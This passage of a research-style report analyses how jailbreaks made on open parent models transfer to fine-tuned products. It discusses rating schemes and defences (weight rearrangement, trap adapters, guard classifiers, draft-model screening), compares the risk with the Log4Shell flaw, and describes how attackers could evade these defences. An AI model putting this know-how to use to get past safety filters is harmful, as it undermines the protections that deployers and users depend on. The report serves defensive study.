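A stronger test would repeat Tan and colleagues' experiment on a product whose maker has confirmed the open model it was built on, and compare the results with those from a product that is equally resistant to attack but built on a different model. If the maker has not named the base model, prompts such as ProFLingo's might identify it.

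As with ProFLingo's prompts, a jailbreak may fail only because a filter stopped it. Anthropic says the classifiers accompanying its Claude Fable 5 model block many cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones as a margin of safety. The company also relies on access controls, the model's own safety training and later monitoring. A jailbreak that fails on a product with these external safeguards could still work on another company's product that uses the same model without them.

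### Whether reach counts towards severity

If attacks transfer easily between related products, a jailbreak that works on a popular parent model should be rated more serious than one that works on a single product. Rating systems for jailbreaks are new and differ on this question.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks. The framework aims to provide a common measure of the severity of attempts to bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards (Kumari, *Explained*). According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the ratings depend on the capability an attacker gains, the scope of the jailbreak and how easy it is to deploy. The article compares the framework to CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws.

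"Scope" could be taken to mean the number of models affected, but an earlier draft by one of the Forum's members uses a similar idea in another sense. Anthropic's draft scale, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported in early July, adds up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
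- **Breadth** is the number of distinct offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower. None of the axes measures how many models a jailbreak works on. If the Forum means the same thing by scope, a jailbreak that works on eight companies' products gets the same score as one that works on a single product, other things being equal.

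A jailbreak that works on many models could even score lower on Anthropic's scale, because capability gain depends on what attackers can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have rated highly at the time. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, an assessor might give a jailbreak fewer points if several other models, once broken, could do the same harm. Anthropic does not discuss that case. Assessors could still take reach into account, because Anthropic lets them raise a level where they think the axes underestimate the real risk.

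The bug-bounty programme 0DIN scores reach directly. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines four shares, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25\,B_V + 0.15\,B_M + 0.30\,R + 0.30\,F).$$

$B_V$ is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak breaks, $B_M$ the share of models it breaks, $R$ the share of subjects it can be adapted to and $F$ the average quality of the harmful answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak breaks models from three of five vendors and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects and has an average quality of 80%, which gives a score of 6.95 out of 10. If it had worked on only two models from one vendor, the score would have been 5.2. The shares of vendors and models together make up 40% of the maximum score, and breaking another vendor's model adds more than breaking a second model from the same vendor.

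This weighting favours jailbreaks that transfer between developers, such as the two in the CERT note, over those that spread within one model lineage. If a jailbreak worked on an open parent model and on fine-tunes of it that 200 small companies sell as products, Anthropic's axes would not add a point for those products, and 0DIN's formula would do so only if its list of vendors and models included them.

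## Experiments on blocking inherited attacks

A developer who builds on a public parent model cannot stop attackers from downloading the parent and using it to develop attacks. The developer can choose how to fine-tune the parent, whether to alter its weights first, and which filters to put around the finished model. Researchers have tested all three kinds of defence, but seldom against attacks developed on the parent.

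### Ordinary defences against the guided attack

Tan and colleagues tested six published defences against PGP, their guided attack. A perplexity filter, like the one that stopped RoFL's prompts, rejects improbable inputs. In-context defence puts examples of refused requests before each prompt, and self-reminder adds a system message about behaving responsibly. For two other defences, the team added 1,000 examples to the fine-tuning data, either harmful requests paired with refusals or examples that teach the model to identify the user's intent. Circuit breaking trains an adapter to disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful answers.

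The table gives PGP's transfer success rates in per cent for four parent models, each averaged over five fine-tunes. The last column is the mean for all eight parents. The bottom row shows the team's own defence, PGP-Guard.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B | Gemma-7B | All eight parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 67.2 | 75.9 |
| Perplexity filter | 69.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 67.2 | 75.9 |
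| In-context defence | 67.4 | 74.0 | 85.2 | 64.4 | 70.1 |
| Self-reminder | 64.8 | 73.6 | 86.0 | 62.2 | 69.6 |
| Refusal examples | 66.6 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 51.6 | 64.9 |
| Intent examples | 58.8 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.4 | 59.7 |
| Circuit breaking | 54.6 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 52.0 | 58.6 |
| PGP-Guard | 18.2 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 23.4 | 26.1 |

The perplexity filter had no effect because PGP's prompts read like ordinary text. Such filters do work on gibberish prompts like GCG's. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 71% to 9% but left the rate for AutoDAN's readable prompts at 49%.

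Refusal examples lowered the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B by only three points. The parent already refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so training on more such examples probably had little to correct. General preference training did slightly better, cutting PGP's success on the Alpaca fine-tunes by 5 to 13 points. Even with the best ordinary defence for each parent, attacks still succeeded 47% to 67% of the time.

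These figures may overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker made the prompts without taking the defences into account. On the other hand, the team tested each defence alone and did not try a classifier based on a prompt's meaning. Such a classifier might catch many of the prompts, because PGP adds a suffix to the harmful request but leaves the request in plain words.

### Secretly rearranging the parent's weights

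In PGP-Guard, the developer uses a randomly chosen secret key to transform the parent's weights before fine-tuning them. The transformation should leave every output unchanged. An attacker has only the public, untransformed parent.

The key makes two kinds of change. In each feed-forward block, which passes its input through a layer of hidden units, it puts the units in a new order. If $W_1$ and $b_1$ feed the hidden units, $W_2$ reads them out and $P$ is a reordering, then

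$$W_1' = PW_1,\qquad b_1' = Pb_1,\qquad W_2' = W_2P^{\top}.$$

In each attention head, the key rescales matching sets of weights by factors that cancel. It multiplies the query weights by a diagonal matrix $A$ and the key weights by $A^{-1}$. It also multiplies the value weights by a second matrix, $B$, and the output weights by $B^{-1}$.

With the defence, PGP's success rate on fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B fell from 69.6% to 18.2%. Translated requests, which need no knowledge of the parent, broke the undefended fine-tunes at about the same rate (17.4%). The defence had little effect on usefulness. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems was 28.3% without it and 29.3% with it, and the share of valid Python answers on one coding task fell from 83.1% to 80.0%.

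It is unclear why this should work. The protected parent gives the same answer as the public one to every prompt, including every jailbreak, so the protection has to arise during fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues say the protected model uses a different representational basis. But both changes cancel inside the block where they occur, so the output of every layer, which PGP's probes take as input, stays the same. Gupta and colleagues' proof also counts against this explanation, because two networks that differ only in their internal coordinates are equally vulnerable to an attack on the input.

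Reordering the units cannot affect what the model learns. Let $L(\theta)$ be the training loss for weights $\theta$ and $\Pi$ the reordering. The loss is the same in either order, so the gradient is the old gradient reordered, and a training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\Pi\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\Pi\theta)=\Pi\big(\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\big).$$

After any number of training steps, the protected model matches the ordinary fine-tune with its units in a different order, apart from rounding errors. This also holds for Adam, the usual optimiser, because it applies the same rule to every weight. Reordering does prevent people from merging models, and members of the same team had earlier used these transformations for that purpose. Merging averages weights position by position, so it fails when the positions no longer match, but a text attack does not depend on positions.

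Rescaling can change what the model learns. Suppose the output depends on a product $p=uv$, and let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to $p$. One step of plain gradient descent changes the product by about

$$\Delta p \approx -\eta g\,(u^2+v^2).$$

With $u=v=1$, the bracket is 2. If the key multiplies $u$ by 3 and divides $v$ by 3, the product is still 1 but the bracket is about 9.1, so the same training step moves the model more than four times as far. With Adam, it would move about 1.7 times as far. The defence could therefore act like fine-tuning with a different learning rate for each part of the attention heads. Tan and colleagues do not name their optimiser or give the range of the scaling factors, so the size of this effect is unknown.

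Other results from the same paper count against this explanation. PGP's success barely depended on the ordinary learning rate. The test losses of protected and unprotected fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B also overlapped closely, which would be surprising if the two had learned very differently.

The comparison with other parents is even harder to explain. In the revised experiments, PGP prompts made on a model other than the fine-tune's parent often succeeded on more than 60% of requests. Even prompts from Llama-2-13B, a weak source, averaged about 37% on fine-tunes of other parents. With PGP-Guard, prompts made on the fine-tune's own parent succeeded on an average of 26%. According to these figures, rescaling a parent's attention heads disrupts the attack more than replacing the parent with another company's model.

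The transformation may also slightly change the protected parent's outputs. Llama models rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on each token's position, and the paper's formula omits this step. If the transformation scales the two coordinates of a pair by different amounts, the scaling factors no longer cancel after the rotation.

Two simple tests could settle much of this, but Tan and colleagues report neither. The first is to send PGP's prompts to the protected parent before any fine-tuning. The prompts should break it exactly as often as they break the public parent. The second is to apply the reordering and the rescaling separately.

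They tested whether an attacker could guess the key. For each of three parents, they applied a random key to the public weights, fine-tuned stand-ins from the result and ran PGP again, ten times in all. The best of the ten attempts succeeded on an average of 29.9% of requests. For Llama-2-7B, the best attempts averaged about 23% across the five fine-tunes, compared with 18.2% without guessing. Picking the best of ten noisy results could produce a gain of that size. The experiment suggests that single guesses are of little use, but it does not show that secrecy protects the model. An attacker could also train stand-ins under many random keys and look for prompts that work under all of them. Each trial took about 12 GPU hours, so this would need only a modest amount of compute.

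The defence also requires the developer to keep the finished model private. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the protected weights could recover an approximate key, so the defence would not help the many developers who publish their fine-tunes. The same team designed the attack and the defence, and little theory supports the result, so it needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

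### Adapters trained to resist suffixes

PGP worked about as well on models with ordinary adapters as on full fine-tunes, but suffixes almost never transferred in either direction between a parent model and a copy with one of *Snare*'s defensive adapters.

Adapter size does not explain the difference, because Du and colleagues' defensive adapters have the same rank as Tan and colleagues' ordinary ones and modify the same two sets of attention weights. The defensive adapters were trained with a different aim, which fits the margin argument's prediction that the direction of a weight change matters more than its size.

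Du and colleagues train the adapter to mislead programs that search for suffixes. They choose 100 tokens that are rare in normal text and teach the model to make suffixes containing them look promising to the search program without giving harmful answers. The search should then either stall or produce a suffix that contains one of these recognisable tokens. The model also learns to respond to such suffixes with a harmless answer that is not a refusal, so an attacker who checks only for refusal phrases will stop too early. AutoDAN stopped too early in this way on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, where every prompt it counted as a success drew a harmless answer.

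The results are good but weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The abstract reports an average attack success rate below 0.01%, but the results table lists 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. Even the 1% leaves out harmful answers to suffixes containing one of the chosen tokens, because Du and colleagues count a traceable attack as defended. Across five attacks on three models with 100 requests each, 124 of 1,500 attempts produced a harmful answer, or about 8%, compared with 53% without the defence. One attack, designed to transfer between models, accounted for 91 of the 124.

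Counting those cases as defended makes sense only if the operator blocks prompts that contain the tokens. The method's cut-off rule guarantees only that at least 80% of ordinary prompts pass. The actual false alarm rate may be far below 20%, since the tokens are rare.

The harmful requests used to train the adapters and the test requests both came from JailbreakBench, so the defence may do worse on new requests. Du and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew the chosen tokens and avoided them. In that test, GCG failed on all 25 requests to Qwen-2.5-7B, whereas it succeeded on 28% of requests without the defence.

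In all these tests, the attacker searched for suffixes on the defended model. An attacker who searches on the public parent never encounters the traps, so the suffix they find will contain one of the tokens only by chance. Tracing therefore offers little protection against inherited attacks, and the case for using these adapters against them depends on the transfer results in *Snare*. Those results cover only suffixes, so they do not show whether a role-play prompt that works on the parent would also fail.

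### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate program, so a company can replace it without retraining the model. Du and colleagues tested several filters against the same attacks. For each filter, the table gives the average share of attempts that still succeeded and the delay the filter added.

| Filter | What it checks | Attacks that still succeeded (%) | Added delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
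| None | – | 53 | – |
| Perplexity filter | prompt | 36 | 0.09 |
| Llama Guard | prompt | 26 | 0.38 |
| Llama Guard | prompt and answer | 25 | 0.41 |
| WildGuard | prompt | under 1 | 2.30 |
| WildGuard | prompt and answer | 1 | 2.23 |
| GuardReasoner | prompt | under 1 | 10.44 |
| GuardReasoner | prompt and answer | 1 | 12.28 |

The best classifiers stopped nearly all the attacks, whichever model they protected. They need additional memory, about 16 gigabytes for GuardReasoner and 29 for WildGuard, while Du and colleagues' adapter takes about 16 megabytes. The rates are for attacks designed to fool only the model, not the classifiers.

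Cai and colleagues also measured false alarms on ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge questions. Llama Guard 2 let through 98% of these and a perplexity filter 88%. Because attacks are rare, even a 2% false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. If a product receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and the filter catches 900 of those, it will also block about 20,000 harmless requests, or roughly 96% of everything it blocks. The false-alarm rate could well be higher for questions about medicine or computer security, which the test set did not target.

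### Using transfer to detect attacks

Cai and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that defenders could use transfer to block attacks. If a jailbreak made for a large model often works on small ones too, defenders can test the prompt on a small model first. In their design, a draft model with about 130 million parameters writes 20 answers, and Llama Guard 2 checks each one along with the prompt. If it flags more than 15% of the answers as unsafe, the large model never receives the prompt.

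The defense can work even if the attack does not transfer reliably. Ordinary questions almost never led the small models to write anything unsafe, so even a few unsafe drafts suggest an attack. If each draft were independently unsafe with probability 0.4, at least four of the 20 would be unsafe 98% of the time. That chance falls to 59% at a probability of 0.2 and 13% at 0.1. For an ordinary question, with a probability of 0.01, it is about one in 25,000. The real drafts are not independent, but the example shows why the defense can work when transfer is weak but not when it is very weak.

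With OPT-125M as the draft model, the design reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the prompt alone. The average reduction was 57% for GCG's suffixes and 7.7% for AutoDAN's prompts. GCG's suffixes also transferred to the small models far more often, at rates of up to 0.88, while most of the rates for AutoDAN's prompts were below 0.2. Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the large model's finished answer, the average reduction was 17.4%, with a standard deviation of 44.7. With that average and standard deviation, the design must have missed more attacks than Llama Guard 2 in some tests.

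The main gain is speed. The design rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for a complete answer from Qwen1.5-72B and then checking it could take more than 334 seconds. The reported false-alarm rate was 2%, the same as for Llama Guard 2 alone. However, according to an appendix, accuracy on ordinary prompts reaches 95% at a threshold of 20%. A stricter threshold of 15% should cause more false alarms, so the true rate may be closer to 5%.

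An attacker who knows about the draft model could look for prompts that break the large model but not the small one. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they did not test this claim. Their argument applies mainly to searches that use gradients from both models, because an attacker who rewrites prompts in ordinary language doesn't need the models to share a vocabulary.

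Inherited attacks may be a particular problem for this design. Plain suffixes made on a parent work much better on its fine-tunes than on unrelated models, so an unrelated draft model would be least likely to react to them. A small model distilled from the parent might detect more, but none of these studies tested one. A related draft model would also probably be easier to fool along with the product if the two shared a vocabulary.

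### Filters that many products share

Cai and colleagues' design depends on Llama Guard 2, a public model, to judge the drafts. If many companies use the same filter, they share its blind spots even if they built their products on different base models. In Du and colleagues' tests, a random-search suffix attack still succeeded on 37% of requests to Qwen, 52% to Llama and 32% to Vicuna when Llama Guard checked the prompts. The same filter thus let the same kind of attack through to three models from different developers, though the attacker made separate suffixes for each model, so the tests do not show that one prompt can defeat all three.

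An attacker can download a public filter and practise on it, just as they can with a public parent model. The attack must still defeat the model behind the filter, so a company whose parent model and filter both differ from its competitors' should be harder to breach with a transferred attack. None of these studies took prompts made to pass a public filter and tested them on several products that use it.

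## Comparison with a flaw in a shared software library

Companies that install the same public filter run identical copies of it, as programs that include the same library do. Companies that fine-tune the same parent model run altered copies, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. Tan and colleagues nevertheless warn that a weakness in a released parent could threaten a family of products, including products not yet deployed. How far the comparison with a library holds depends on how many descendants an attack reaches, whether it works every time, what the attacker must know and how a repair spreads. Log4Shell, a well-known recent library flaw, has a public record on each of these points.

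### The Log4Shell flaw

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to record events such as logins and errors. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), its volunteer maintainers accepted a new feature in July 2013 that let the library look up data stored elsewhere. Goers's advisory, *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), explains that if lookups in log messages were switched on, anyone who controlled the text of a message could make the library load code from a remote server and run it. Programs often log text that strangers send them, such as a username, so an attacker only had to get one short string into the log. Because the library itself acted on the string, the same string worked wherever the vulnerable code was reachable. The flaw became public on 9 December 2021. A day later the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, released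 version 2.15.0, which turned the lookups off by default. Version 2.16.0 removed them altogether on 13 December, according to Tenable's *CVE-2021-44228*, a copy of the public record of the flaw. Every product that included Log4j then had to adopt the fix.

### How many descendants an attack reaches

Google (2021) searched Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, and found that more than 17,000 packages, about 4% of the collection, depended on the vulnerable code. The median security advisory for that collection affects less than 0.1% of it. Not all of these packages were necessarily exploitable, because an attacker could use the flaw only where a program logged outside text with the lookups switched on. In *Apache Log4j CVEs*, the Apache Software Foundation declines to estimate how many systems were affected, saying any figure would be speculation. The Cyber Safety Review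 Board found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, though it found no authoritative source on exploitation.

For language models, by contrast, there are good measurements of how often an attack works on a descendant, but only for a small number of descendants. PGP, the guided attack, broke all 40 of Tan and colleagues' main fine-tuned models, with success rates from 58% on a fine-tune of Llama-2-13B to 97% on a fine-tune of DeepSeek. As of October 2026, no study seems to have tried prompts made on a popular parent against a large share of its published descendants. Even such a study would miss private products. Log4j's maintainers had the same difficulty, because they had no list of the organisations that used the library.

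Vulnerable library code also stays the same through several levels of dependency, whereas a model's weights change with each round of fine-tuning. Most of the affected Java packages depended on Log4j only indirectly. In an early count that also covered a related package, Google found that the vulnerable code was most often five levels down. About 54% of the GCG suffixes that worked on Llama-2-7B still worked on its fine-tunes. If each further generation removed the same proportion, about 16% would work after three generations. The real losses might be smaller, since the suffixes that survive one round of fine-tuning are probably more robust, but experiments on plain suffixes have tested only the first generation.

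### Whether it works every time

A program that logged the Log4Shell string with lookups switched on would act on it every time. The same string also worked for any purpose, since the harmful code sat on the attacker's server and could be anything. A jailbreak found by automated search usually works for only one harmful request. Tan and colleagues ran a new search for each request, which took about ten minutes with GCG and three with PGP.

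Their results for Llama-2-7B can illustrate a case in which five companies each built a product on the same parent model. Of the 100 harmful requests tried on each product, suffixes made on the parent succeeded on 26, 21, 27, 23 and 25, and PGP's prompts succeeded on 69, 66, 78, 66 and 69. Whether this resembles a single flaw shared by five products depends on what counts as a breach.

Both attacks breach all five products if any harmful answer counts as a breach. That is a low standard, because a product that complies with one request in 100 counts the same as one that complies with all of them. If the attacker wants an answer to a specific request from a specific product, a suffix works about one time in four and a PGP prompt about seven times in ten.

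The comparison with a library needs a stricter measure, the share of prompts that work unchanged on all five products. Tan and colleagues report a success rate for each product but not this joint figure, and the five rates do not determine it. If $k_i$ is the number of prompts out of $N$ that work on product $i$, the number $J$ that work on all five can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{5}k_i-4N\Big)\ \le\ J\ \le\ \min_i k_i.$$

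The number of prompts that worked on all five products is at most 21 for the suffixes and 66 for PGP, because any such prompt must have worked on the product where its attack did worst. The number could be as low as 0 for both, since even PGP's prompts failed 152 times in total across the five products, enough for each of the 100 prompts to have failed at least once.

A simple guess within this range is to treat the products as independent and multiply the five rates, which gives 0.08% for the suffixes and 16% for PGP. That guess is too low, because the products have a parent in common. Every success in these totals is a prompt that also worked on the parent, and only 45 suffixes and 87 PGP prompts did. If $M$ prompts work on the parent and the products are independent apart from that, the expected number that work on all five is

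$$J \approx M\prod_{i=1}^{5}\frac{k_i}{M}.$$

This gives about 2 suffixes and 28 PGP prompts out of 100. The table sets out all the figures.

| What counts as a breach | Suffixes made on the parent | Guided attack (PGP) |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful answer from the product | 5 of 5 products | 5 of 5 products |
| An answer to one chosen request from one product | 24% on average | 70% on average |
| The same prompt works on all five: possible range | 0 to 21% | 0 to 66% |
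| The same, if the products were independent | under 0.1% | 16% |
| The same, if they were independent among prompts that work on the parent | 2% | 28% |

The true joint figures are probably higher than the independent estimates. Tan and colleagues' probes, trained on some fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B, could often predict which prompts would transfer to another, so a prompt's success on some products is evidence that it will succeed on the next. The strength of that evidence is unclear, because the probes may partly have learned to recognise prompts that fail on the parent, and the estimates of 2% and 28% already allow for those.

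PGP's joint figures also don't come from testing one set of prompts on all five products. The team built a separate set for each product, using the other four fine-tunes as stand-ins. A real attacker would more likely make one set from their own stand-ins and send it to every product, and that set might do better or worse. The team did try a single set of plain suffixes on all five products, so the joint figure for those would need only a count of existing results.

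The average number of products that a prompt breaks does not depend on the overlap. It is 1.2 out of five for the suffixes and 3.5 for PGP. At most about a quarter of the suffixes could therefore have worked on all five products, so a plain suffix works far less widely than the Log4Shell string. PGP comes closer, but about 30% or more of its prompts must have failed on at least one product.

### What the attacker must know

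Attackers using Log4Shell did not need to know whether a server used Log4j, because sending the attack string took so little effort that they could try every server they could reach. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts a second, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, although security researchers looking for vulnerable systems also sent many. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw's severity 10 out of 10, partly because an attacker needed no account on the target system and no action by a user.

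To use an inherited attack, the attacker needs to know the target's parent model. Tan and colleagues cite two companies, Replit and Phind, that have said publicly which open models they built on, and research that identifies a model's parent from its answers alone with over 90% accuracy. An attacker who cannot identify the parent could copy the Log4Shell approach and send prompts made on each of several popular parents. This would require a separate search for each parent and request, and would lead to many more refused prompts, which a company could notice.

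An attacker using PGP can download stand-ins for the target from Hugging Face instead of training them. Training the probes then takes two or three minutes on an ordinary processor. The attack is therefore harder than pasting a string into a form, but one person with a suitable graphics processor can readily carry it out.

The two cases differ more in what the attacker gains. Log4Shell let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. An attacker who has the weights of Llama-2-7B can already jailbreak the model on their own machine, and PGP succeeds more often on it than on any of the five fine-tunes. They therefore have little reason to attack a product for general harmful text. A stronger reason would be to get something the parent model lacks, such as private training data, specialist skill or access to a company's records and tools. The experiments used general harmful requests, so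 the results do not show whether an inherited attack would give access to any of these.

### How a repair spreads

Java packages commonly name the exact version of each library they use. A package that named Log4j 2.14.1 kept using it until someone changed the number, and a package that included Log4j through other packages often had to wait for their maintainers to update first. By 19 December 2021, Google found fixed versions for only 25% of the affected packages. Fewer than half of the Java packages affected by earlier critical flaws had fixed versions. In npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, developers often name a range of versions, so a program picks up a fix the next time someone builds it. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, and reported that one US government department had spent 33,000 hours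 on its response.

A fully fine-tuned model is a separate, altered copy of its parent, so its developer cannot bring in a correction by updating a version number, as they could with a shared library. If Meta released a corrected Llama-2-7B, existing full fine-tunes of the old version would stay the same. A fine-tune is like a program whose developer copied the library's code into it and then rewrote parts of the copy.

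The direct remedy is to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected parent with the same data, which the company would need to have kept. This takes little computation for a small model and a light fine-tune. The company would also have to test the new product, because a corrected parent could behave differently in ways unrelated to safety.

Two shortcuts might work, though Tan and colleagues tested neither. A developer who keeps an adapter in a separate file could attach it to the corrected parent, which would be the closest thing to updating a library. The adapter's weights were trained to work with the old parent, so the result would depend on how much the correction changed. A developer with a full fine-tune could subtract the old parent's weights from the corrected parent's and add the difference to the product. If the correction shifts the weights by $c$ and fine-tuning had shifted them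 by $d$, the margin argument gives

$$m(x,\theta+d+c) \approx m(x,\theta)+\nabla_\theta m(x,\theta)\cdot d+\nabla_\theta m(x,\theta)\cdot c.$$

Suppose an attack has a margin of 2.0 on the old parent and 0.5 on the fine-tune, and the correction lowers the parent's margin by 3. The fine-tune's margin would then fall to −2.5, and its chance of complying would fall from 62% to 8%. As with merging, the approximation may fail when the shifts are large.

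A fix is also harder to find for a model than for a library. The Log4j maintainers could remove the feature that caused the flaw, and few programs depended on that feature. Nobody has found a comparable part to remove from a chat model. The first Log4j fix was incomplete. According to the Apache Software Foundation, version 2.15.0 left some unusual configurations open to attack, and changing a setting, as some users had done instead of upgrading, did not close the remaining gap. Further releases followed until 28 December. But the maintainers could identify the cause of the flaw, and after a few weeks they had dealt with it in the library itself.

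### Attacks that do not need the parent

A string written for Log4j does nothing to a program that lacks the vulnerable code. The Apache Software Foundation lists Log4net and Log4cxx, two logging libraries from the same project, as unaffected. All the breaches caused by Log4Shell can therefore be put down to one component. For models, that share has to be estimated by comparing prompts made on the target's own parent with prompts made elsewhere:

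$$s = \frac{r_{\text{own}}-r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{own}}},$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the two success rates. For a library flaw, $s$ is 1. It is 0 if knowing the parent gives no advantage.

For plain suffixes, the share varies widely. On HarmBench, $s$ is 0.90 for Qwen2.5's fine-tunes (31.0% against 3.0%) and 0.06 for DeepSeek's (25.2% against 23.6%) when suffixes made on the parent are compared with those made on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together. Suffixes made on a single wrong parent might transfer less well than those made on two models, so these values may understate the effect of ancestry.

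The share is smaller for PGP. In the revised experiments by Tan and colleagues, prompts made on the wrong parent often succeeded on more than 60% of requests to a fine-tune, while the highest rate for the right parent on the same targets was 83%, so $s$ is below 0.28 for any pair above 60%. Prompts made on Qwen-7B did better on DeepSeek's fine-tune than on Qwen-7B's own. The right parent was usually the best source, but an attacker who guessed the wrong parent would still have broken many of the products.

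These figures support a modest version of the comparison, in which a shared parent raises the odds that an attack works on every product built from it. The increase can be large, and for Qwen2.5 it was tenfold. It affects all the companies that chose that parent, so an attacker who succeeds against one has reason to try the others. For an insurer or government department that relies on several such products, this shared risk matters more than the success rate against any one of them, because buying from different suppliers would give less protection than it seems to.

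The objection is that products can have more in common than a parent model. Jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as the two in the CERT note that worked on eight companies' chatbots, need no shared weights. A closer software parallel would be a mistake that many programmers make independently, such as running a user's text as a command. Each developer has to correct that kind of mistake in their own code. If unrelated models are vulnerable because their developers all taught them to refuse in much the same way, correcting one parent would help only its future fine-tunes.

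The two explanations lead to different advice for a company choosing a model. If inherited weaknesses are the main problem, picking a less popular parent offers some protection, because fewer attackers will have practised on it. Judging by the plain-suffix results, a company that moved from Qwen2.5 to an equally strong, unrelated parent would escape most of the suffixes made on Qwen2.5, but judging by the revised PGP results, it might escape only a minority of the prompts.
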